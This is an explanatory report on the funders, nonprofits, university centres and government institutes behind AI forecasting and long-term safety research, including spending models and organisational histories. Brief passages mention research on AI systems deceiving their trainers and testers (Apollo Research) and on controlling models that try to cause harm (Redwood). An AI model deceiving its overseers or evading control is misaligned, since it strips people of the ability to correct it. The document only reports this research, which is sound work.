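# Who Funds and Conducts AI Forecasting and Long-Term AI Safety Research

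## What these organisations do and how they depend on each other

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach given capabilities and what effects they will have. Long-term AI safety research is technical and governance work on preventing severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's. AI companies employ people in both fields. Outside the companies, a small group of philanthropic funders, research nonprofits, university centres and government institutes produces most of the work, and many of them pay, advise or recruit from one another. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

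### What the two fields cover

Some forecasters survey AI researchers, some combine many people's guesses on platforms such as Metaculus, and others project trends in computing power or write scenarios. Researchers and forecasters use "timelines" to mean estimates of when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, where "transformative" means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Definitions greatly affect these estimates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound almost alike. Most of this literature is on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, so little of it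 has gone through journal peer review.

Safety research includes methods for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to understand a model's internal workings, and proposals for law and company policy. People disagree about how broadly to define the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the label should cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, including bias and privacy violations. They criticise the tendency among safety researchers to reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, takes the narrower view. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, a public call for applications on topics it had named, excluded work that was not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risk. A study of biased hiring software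 would probably have been ineligible.

### Why the same funders pay for both

A funder trying to prevent harm from future AI has to decide how much to spend, how fast and on what, and these decisions depend on when it expects transformative AI to arrive. If that is thirty years away, it makes sense to invest the money, train students and pay for slow academic work, but if it is three years away, a doctorate that starts today will finish too late. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) wrote that forecasting matters because it helps people plan safety and governance research.

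Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the question into a calculation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability across most domains.) They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk. Each year the funder can save, and earn interest, or spend on research or on influence over AI development. Past spending builds up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Leaving aside a discount for other catastrophes, the funder looks for the spending plan that maximises

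P(success) = ∫ p(t) · S(t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and S(t) is the chance of success given the preparedness at that time. Timelines enter through p(t). When most of the probability falls in the next few years, money still in the bank after that does little good.

For a safety problem of medium difficulty, the model's optimal spending rate this decade is about 30 percent of capital a year if the median AGI arrival date is 2030, about 12 percent if it is 2040, and 10 percent if it is 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the actual rate at the time was at most 3 percent. The model's results depend on their guesses about diminishing returns and the growth of donations, and they urge readers to try their own guesses. In another model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the optimal rate never exceeds 5 percent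 a year, even if AGI is coming soon, and its author says the model is certainly not correct. Both models support faster spending under short timelines, the second only tentatively, but their rates differ about sixfold.

The same approach can estimate the value of a forecast. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) models a funder who goes from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones, and changes the spending plan to match. In the model, the funder gains 40 percent in utility, compared with 20 percent for a change of mind in the other direction. These gains give a safety funder a clear reason to pay for forecasting, although the example assumes a very large change of mind.

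Funders' recent decisions fit this argument. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives shorter timelines as the first reason for larger grants and faster decisions. One new team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates. The post also cites an expected wave of new donations that the field needs to be ready to absorb. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) writes that as timelines shortened, Coefficient's AI grantmakers put more effort into finding founders for organisations they thought were missing. They closed the governance call to free up staff for this.

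That call had included both timelines research and policy work under strategic analysis. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* also lists forecasting alongside alignment research and governance. Open Philanthropy produced its own forecasts too. Ajeya Cotra wrote her 2020 "Biological Anchors" report for it, which estimated when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues call her framework the most influential of its type. Google DeepMind safety researchers later used her median estimate of 2052 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) to help argue that a broad range of timelines is plausible.

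Many early funders and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some also believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If a technology has even a small chance of deciding how the whole future goes, preventing a bad outcome can look like a better use of money than most charity. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, similarly attributed its early interest in AI to a low probability of a very big outcome. People who expect transformative AI within five years can worry about it without holding any view about the far future. Berger also said that the effective altruist label now carries a lot of baggage and that many of his staff come from elsewhere, though Coefficient still funds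 much of the movement's infrastructure.

### The kinds of organisation

Donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, provide the money. Grantmakers find and vet projects for donors. Coefficient Giving does this mainly for Good Ventures. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy design giving strategies for wealthy people and recommend grants for them to make. Regranting means giving money to an intermediary or individual who chooses the final recipients. On the Manifund platform, individual "regrantors" make these choices.

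Several kinds of organisation do this work. Redwood Research is a research nonprofit, Epoch AI is a forecasting group, and BlueDot Impact runs a training programme. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University, the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and Google DeepMind has its own safety team.

Few of these organisations stay in one category. BlueDot began by training people and in 2026 started making grants at scale, taking over a Coefficient programme for people changing careers. The nonprofit FAR.AI lists CSET among its principal funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The UK institute's Alignment Project pools money from philanthropic funds and from companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

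In the table, the starting years for funders and BlueDot come from Manifund, and a dash means Manifund gives no founding date. Coefficient, which the charity evaluator GiveWell started with Good Ventures, has three possible starting dates. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* says it could be considered seven, ten or thirteen years old in 2024.

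| Body | Kind | Starting year | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Donor | 2011 | Pays for many of the grants Coefficient recommends |
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker | 2011, 2014 or 2017 | Finds and vets grants in AI safety and other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grantmaker | 2019 | Organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Macroscopic | Grantmaker | 2019 | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
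| OpenAI Foundation | Donor and grantmaker | 2025 | Health, AI resilience and civil society |
| Schmidt Sciences | Donor and grantmaker | – | Academic science, including AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser | 2018 | Advises major donors and runs its own funds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund | 2023 | Fast grants for time-sensitive gaps |
| Transformative AI Fund | Grantmaker | 2026 (predecessor 2017) | Early-stage grants to people and new organisations |
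| Lightcone Commons | Grantmaker | 2026 | Grant rounds for several funders at once |
| Manifund | Regranter | 2023 | Public proposals and independent regrantors |
| BlueDot Impact | Training programme | 2022 | Courses, and since 2026 grants at scale |
| Redwood Research | Research nonprofit | – | Technical safety, including control of untrusted AI |
| Resolution | Research nonprofit | 2026 | Alignment research |
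| FAR.AI | Research nonprofit | – | Technical safety research and field-building |
| METR | Research nonprofit | – | Measures what AI agents can do unaided |
| Epoch AI | Forecasting group | – | Data on AI trends, benchmarks and economics |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting group | – | Expert panels on AI's progress and effects |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | – | Pools public predictions |
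| CSET | University centre | – | Research on security and technology; some grants |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | – | Model evaluation and alignment funding |
| Google DeepMind safety team | Company safety team | – | Technical safety for its company's models |

Some people hold several of these roles at once. Cotra and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, both sit on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Caleb Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

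### One grant, from donor to paper

Suppose that in December 2025 three researchers at a small US nonprofit apply to Coefficient Giving's governance call. They want to measure the length of software tasks that AI agents can finish unaided, and to work out what the trend means for company safeguards. The researchers and the sums are invented, but the timings come from the terms of the call and from Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process*.

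Coefficient's first application form takes at most an hour to complete, and a full proposal takes another two to six hours. Coefficient aims to answer each within three weeks. Before it answers a full proposal, it can ask outside advisers to review the application and, with the applicants' permission, share it with more than 20 other philanthropists. Several funders can therefore receive the same opinion of a project.

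A grantmaker next investigates for one to three months, which takes about 20 hours of the applicants' time, and may suggest changes to the project. Senior staff discuss the write-up for a week or two and conditionally approve $600,000 over two years. Coefficient's main company normally recommends the grant to a legally separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carries out its own checks before paying. Over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have been paid, so in practice Coefficient makes the decision. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and 76 days for universities outside the US.

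If every step takes its full stated time, an applicant receives the money about five and a half months after submitting the first form. Some grants now move much faster. In 2026 Coefficient approved a first grant for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

The team hires a fourth member from a BlueDot course and uses Epoch AI's data on computing power. About every six months the grantmaker calls to ask how things are going. Coefficient requires no written report by default, so much of what it learns never becomes public. Muehlhauser considers this kind of private information about grantees one of Coefficient's advantages as a funder. The researchers send a draft to acquaintances at a company safety team and at the UK institute, correct it, and post the paper online. The company team may use the results to plan its safeguards. Coefficient's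 staff may also read them when they revise their timelines, which affect how much they give the following year and to whom. In that case, the grant helps produce the evidence for later grants, perhaps including its own renewal.

A smaller project would probably have applied elsewhere, since Coefficient's call for proposals steered requests below $200,000 a year towards other funders. On Manifund, the team could have posted its proposal publicly and received money from a single regrantor within days. At SFF, several evaluators would have scored the proposal, and the S-process would have set the amount by combining their scores into one allocation.

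### Counting money and staff

A commitment is money promised in an approved grant, and a disbursement is money paid out. If Coefficient approves the $600,000 in spring 2026 and pays half at once and the rest a year later, the grant adds $600,000 to its commitments for 2026 but $300,000 to its disbursements. Manifund cites a report that by September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had disbursed nearly $200 million.

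Regranting creates a different problem, double counting. If a donor gives BlueDot $1 million and BlueDot passes $400,000 of it to individuals, the grants add up to $1.4 million, although the donor gave only $1 million. Manifund's table contains some overlaps like this, but its compiler thinks they are too small to change the overall picture.

Staff counts are usually given in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time or two working half time. The counts depend on judgements about whom to include. Coefficient has 43 people on AI-focused grantmaking teams, but Manifund credits it with 75 FTE for AI safety by adding a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. The figure for SFF is 10, which matches its organising company's staff list and excludes the twelve part-time evaluators who made the 2026 recommendations. Grants per FTE would therefore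 measure quite different things for different funders.

### Who produces the evidence

Most of the evidence about these organisations comes from people inside the field. Organisations write their own histories, funders describe their procedures and publish their grant databases, and forecasting groups keep the records that others can use to check them. Researchers in or near the field also produce many of the counts of people and papers.

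Outsiders cannot see every grant. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the organisation published almost all its grants but withheld some for reasons of safety, privacy or impact, for instance where publicity could help a grantee's political opponents. Other grants appear late. Manifund's compiler found that Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, was still missing from the public database in November 2026, months after its announcement. This outside check is useful, but Manifund is itself a funder and raises money from some of the same donors.

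Reviews from established institutions can also have ties to funders and forecasters. RAND funded the review by Sarma and colleagues from its operating income and philanthropic gifts, and the researchers thank Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, two forecasters whose work they discuss, for comments. They disclose these ties and say that donors did not influence the findings. They also disclose that language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked.

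Much of the remaining evidence comes from journalists and from scholars who interview or observe people in the field. Some scholars describe the field as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. Journalists and scholars depend less on the funders, but they see fewer of the unpublished grants, rejected applications and private calls.

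## Founding documents and organisational histories

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest independent organisation in the field. According to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its current name in 2013. MIRI originally aimed to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but now campaigns to stop anyone from building it. The field's largest funder became interested in AI partly through arguing with MIRI, and some of the newer nonprofits have hired its former staff.

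### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI says on its history page that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute had moved most of its research to this problem, now called alignment. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to LessWrong, a forum where people in the field still publish and argue.

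After 2013, MIRI worked mainly on mathematics. Its "Agent Foundations" agenda was about how to design a highly reliable reasoner. One problem was how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to verify. Another was how it could reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

In 2017 MIRI's leaders began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they tried more engineering-heavy research alongside the mathematics. By 2020 they doubted that their own research or anyone else's would succeed in time. After ChatGPT made the subject popular, they turned to politicians and the public. In 2025 MIRI drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and it now holds that all AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment.

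MIRI's history of itself admits that it was founded to accelerate the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and that its efforts have failed. Both admissions are believable, because an organisation has little reason to invent them. But the history is tidier than what people wrote at the time. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, on a grant page that MIRI's staff reviewed, gave the founding mission as helping humanity prepare for such machines, which sounds much more cautious. Open Philanthropy also noted that MIRI had announced a machine-learning agenda in May 2016. MIRI's history omits this agenda, so a reader would think that MIRI worked only on mathematics until 2017.

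### How a charity evaluator came to fund AI safety

Holden Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He found them fascinating but for years thought they were probably wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 while running the organisation, explains what changed his mind.

His main reason for doubt had been that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He assumed that a topic this important would have a community of experts, and that they ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments. He also thought he knew the best counterargument, which he published in 2012. MIRI expected advanced AI to be an "agent", which pursues goals through its own actions, but he thought engineers might be able to build it as a "tool", which works out answers and leaves people to act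 on them. He rejected an argument he often heard from MIRI's supporters, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity, although MIRI itself consistently opposed such arguments.

GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs in September 2011 to assess causes that did not fit its usual requirement of a proven, cost-effective and scalable programme. The work became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and Open Philanthropy credits both GiveWell and Good Ventures with creating it.

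Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete counterarguments. In January 2014 his team started a brief study of the area, which it later published as Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

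The biggest change came later that year, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it because its message was so close to MIRI's, but it received a lot of positive attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his tool argument against the book. A conference in January 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools.

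In 2016, Karnofsky made the public case for AI as a priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He judged the cause by its importance, its neglectedness and how much useful work a funder could support. His central claim was that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and he was more confident that the chance was at least 1 percent. "Transformative AI" was Open Philanthropy's own term, which he had defined in an earlier post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

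Karnofsky thought a funder should treat a technology that might be 20 years away as urgent, because philanthropy often takes decades to pay off. If the chance of it arriving in that time had been negligible, he would still have funded the area, but at a lower priority. The 20-year estimate also weakened his biggest reservation, that AI methods would change so much before the danger arrived that technical work done at the time would be irrelevant. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify the work. Most of what he committed in the first year was senior staff time rather than money.

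Karnofsky's account is unusually good evidence for an organisational history because he links to what he wrote in 2011, 2012 and 2014, so readers can compare his memory with his earlier views. He also says he became less willing to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an idea, and more willing to give weight to arguments that got attention from people in effective altruism. His reason was that no academic field had the relevant expertise on AI risk. This is a fair point, but the change affected Open Philanthropy's later choices and removed one of the few outside checks on a funder whose advisers came largely from the effective altruism community.

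His successor, Alexander Berger, makes a similar admission in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger says that he was initially sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that people with short timelines had made more accurate predictions than he had. Both men say they underrated a cause that their organisation now funds heavily. Someone who had become more sceptical of that cause would be less likely to end up writing the annual letter, so these admissions are poor evidence of how often people in the field changed their minds, or in which direction.

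### The 2015 grant round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014, organised the January 2015 conference that influenced Karnofsky. Elon Musk took part and then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. CSER (2015), a research centre at Cambridge with Musk as an adviser, announced the gift on 15 January. That month FLI also issued an open letter, which many AI researchers in universities and companies signed. Musk said their agreement had moved him to give the money. Karnofsky noted that the letter was broad and did not clearly endorse the arguments in *Superintelligence*.

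*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes the results FLI announced on 1 July. FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, about $6 million of Musk's money was planned for the first wave. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which accounts for most of the difference.

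The round covered much more than MIRI's research, including projects on how AI systems could learn people's preferences, on making AI explain its decisions, on economic effects and on human control of weapons. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The forecasting project AI Impacts also received a small grant of $49,310, which together with a smaller one from Bostrom's institute at Oxford would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

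FLI later put more effort into public policy. It originally asked how research could make AI robust and beneficial, and has since also asked whether governments should allow some systems at all. By October 2025 it was publicising a finding that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI, under a headline that mentioned prohibiting superhuman systems.

Open Philanthropy had joined the round partly to gain a say in how FLI chose the projects, and its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes the results. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now the head of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage, of which 10 advanced and four eventually received grants. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, although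 FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. After a year, six of these eight seemed to be going fairly well.

In the update, Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the round as a whole. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism that would have been fairly likely to do similar work without the money. The average project budget was around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Its staff had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to get grants. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought its contribution to these results was probably small, because the round would have gone ahead without it.

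Berger's letter gives a more flattering account, in which Coefficient "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. Its main recorded contribution that year was roughly a sixth of a round that Musk had started, and MIRI had already been working on alignment for more than a decade. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Spending roughly doubled in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and companies became involved.

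Berger's claim fits the following years better. By 2016 Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on AI risk. One of Coefficient's early bets that Berger describes is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. This result is impressive, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many small grants from the same period failed.

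### From MIRI's ideas to MIRI's funder

Open Philanthropy helped fund some of the projects in FLI's 2015 grant round, and it later hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round. Dewey first worked on contract, mapping the field, and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. In 2016 he and Amodei helped it decide whether to fund MIRI. Open Philanthropy had chosen AI as a cause partly because of its staff's earlier conversations with MIRI.

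The review was thorough for a grant of this size. MIRI submitted five recent results from its Agent Foundations research, including two papers that Fallenstein co-wrote. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and seven professors and a graduate student also provided reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the team then met for a full day.

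Most of the reviewers thought the work was difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because the reviewers didn't have time to discuss the work enough. This prediction makes the poor reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, but it leaves a funder with little evidence for judging the work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

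Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided on $500,000 instead. It thought its own assessment might be wrong and wanted a wider range of approaches in a very small field. It also wanted to recognise that MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others did. Open Philanthropy warned on the grant page that renewals would be unlikely after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Yet by July 2022 it had given MIRI over $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The grant page dates from 2016, so it doesn't explain the later increase, but it includes the larger grant that Open Philanthropy turned down and the reasons, which MIRI's own history omits.

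People, money and ideas therefore circulated among the same organisations. Karnofsky encountered MIRI's arguments in 2007, and his organisation's later interest in AI led it to co-fund FLI's round. That round paid for research at MIRI and introduced Open Philanthropy to the man who would help evaluate MIRI. Two training organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality and the summer programme SPARC, also received early support from MIRI, then grants from FLI's round, then separate grants from Open Philanthropy. These connections helped funders find people quickly in a field with few specialists, but they also meant that the specialists who judged a project often knew the people running it. Open Philanthropy tried to limit this problem in MIRI's case by asking mainly for papers from newer staff, since Christiano might have collaborated on older ones.

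### From OpenAI's alignment team to new nonprofits

Christiano is also central to the second lineage. According to his website, he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He left OpenAI in January 2021 and at first worked at ARC alone, on theory. He studied how to build an AI system that tries to do what its operators want, which he calls intent alignment. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* puts ARC's funding from Open Philanthropy at just over $260,000 by July 2022. ARC still does technical alignment research, but Christiano now describes its work more specifically as developing methods for white-box analysis, which means studying a neural network's internal workings as well as its outputs.

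Redwood Research began in the same year with the more practical question of whether researchers could make theoretical alignment proposals work on real models, so that AI companies would find them easy to adopt. Its leaders thought a company would use a safety technique if the pressure to do so outweighed the inconvenience, so Redwood aimed to reduce the inconvenience. Christiano and Karnofsky both joined its board. Buck Shlegeris, its technical head, had worked at MIRI. Daniel Ziegler, who led its first research team, came from OpenAI's alignment team (Filan, 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*).

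Redwood's first project drew both staff and methods from OpenAI. Ziegler's team tried to train a fiction-writing language model never to continue a story with someone getting injured. They used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make the model fail and use the failures as training data. The injuries stood in for rare but catastrophic behaviour in a more powerful system. Redwood's leaders compared the project to earlier research that used human feedback to train models to write summaries. They expected both projects to teach researchers the practical basics before they tried harder methods in which AI tools help people find the failures.

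By July 2022, Redwood had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from SFF, according to the EA Forum. Karnofsky therefore sat on Redwood's board while his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, provided most of its known philanthropic funding. His board seat might have helped Open Philanthropy understand Redwood's work, but it also made an independent assessment harder.

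Redwood has since shifted mostly to control, which means finding ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm. After its first paper on control, its leaders seriously considered closing Redwood and going to work at AI companies. When they weighed the same choice in 2021, they guessed that a focused nonprofit could achieve more than a company team if things went well, but that its results would vary more. They also saw a big risk that their projects would succeed technically and still be of no use. Organisations rarely publish this kind of doubt. Shlegeris and Greenblatt spoke for nearly four hours in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, and Shlegeris said he was glad to have some of Redwood's history on public record. However, both of them decided to stay at Redwood, and former staff might give different reasons for the changes.

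METR started inside ARC as a project to test whether AI models could do extremely dangerous things. The idea was that if a model could, its developer should have to give strong guarantees that it would not. Giving What We Can reports that the donor adviser Longview recommended a $220,000 grant to the project in 2023. The project later became a nonprofit separate from ARC and its theoretical research, but it still tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with RAND to develop and use such tests, including about $17 million for METR. Berger's letter also presents METR and the research group Forethought as good places for the broad strategy work that some long-serving Coefficient staff used to do. Three of them, including Ajeya Cotra, left Coefficient in 2025.

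The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded in 2022, combined technical research with training and public advocacy about catastrophic risk. Apollo Research started as a nonprofit in London in 2023 to find out whether AI models were deceiving the people who trained and tested them, and it still studies this.

FAR.AI, also founded in 2022, has studied robustness, including how to find inputs that make even superhuman systems fail. It also works on interpretability, the attempt to understand how models produce their outputs. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced a new technical governance division, which will develop ways to check companies' safety claims, and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also claims that FAR.AI's research has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, but doesn't name the companies or the practices.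 The announcement is good evidence of how FAR.AI plans to use the money, but weaker evidence of what its founders intended in 2022, because it describes the research that lasted.

### The government institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to find out what the most advanced models could do and what harm they might cause. METR had been studying much the same questions as a project at ARC. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Besides testing models, the institute now funds alignment research through its Alignment Project.

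The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". A new name clearly shows what ministers and officials want the public to think an institute is for, but its staff may continue much of the same research. Christiano was the American institute's technical lead both before and after the change of name. He has since returned to ARC as executive director and still advises the American centre.

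## University centres and university research grants

Small university centres, most started with private donations, produced much of the field's early academic work. The best known include the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Oxford closed FHI in 2024 after years of conflict between the institute and its host faculty.

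### Four centres and their donors

| Centre | Founding gift | What the university supplied | Agenda | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford (2005) | A small part of James Martin's gift of over £70 million | Offices, employment contracts, doctoral students | Human enhancement, then existential risk and AI | Closed in April 2024 |
| CSER, Cambridge (2012) | Seed money from Jaan Tallinn | Two senior professors as co-founders | Extinction and global catastrophe from several causes | Part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity |
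| CHAI, Berkeley (2016) | About $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | Tenured computer scientists and their doctoral students | AI systems that learn what people want | Open, and advised SFF on grants in 2026 |
| CSET, Georgetown (2019) | $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | A home in its School of Foreign Service in Washington | Effects of AI and other new technology on security | Open, and also makes some grants |

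The philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded CSER with Tallinn. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set it up and became its first executive director. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's earliest researchers, describes the two centres as siblings with a shared interest in existential risk.

CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, thinks it is dangerous to give a powerful system a fixed goal, because people are likely to leave out something they care about. CHAI therefore studies systems that are uncertain about people's preferences and look for evidence of them in people's behaviour. This is ordinary work for a computer science department, and reviewers at the field's journals and conferences know how to assess the papers. In 2026 CHAI joined a panel of outside organisations that gave SFF non-binding opinions on disputed grants, according to Manifund.

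CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services. The centre began with questions officials were already asking, such as how China was recruiting AI researchers and where it bought its computer chips. A foreign policy school in Washington was a natural place for this work, and readers could use most of it without having a view on superintelligence.

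FHI fitted its university much less well. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but it eventually employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

### How FHI grew

In 2005, James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford what was then the largest gift in its history. The Future of Humanity Institute's share paid for a few people for three years. The school that Martin funded kept renewing its support, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the total at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

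At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its founder, Bostrom. Much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, including a project for the European Union. Sandberg writes that they sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. From 2013 to 2016, for example, the reinsurance company Amlin gave FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could put the whole industry at risk.

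Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, in 2012. FHI researchers also worked on forecasting, and the key papers listed in the institute's closing statement include two surveys of when experts expected AI to match or exceed human performance.

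The book's success brought in much more money. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors together gave FHI in its first decade. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. It never spent a large part of the 2018 grant, because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

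### The Oxford closure

Sandberg blames the closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues invented a joke unit of administrative work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was the number they counted while getting one small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

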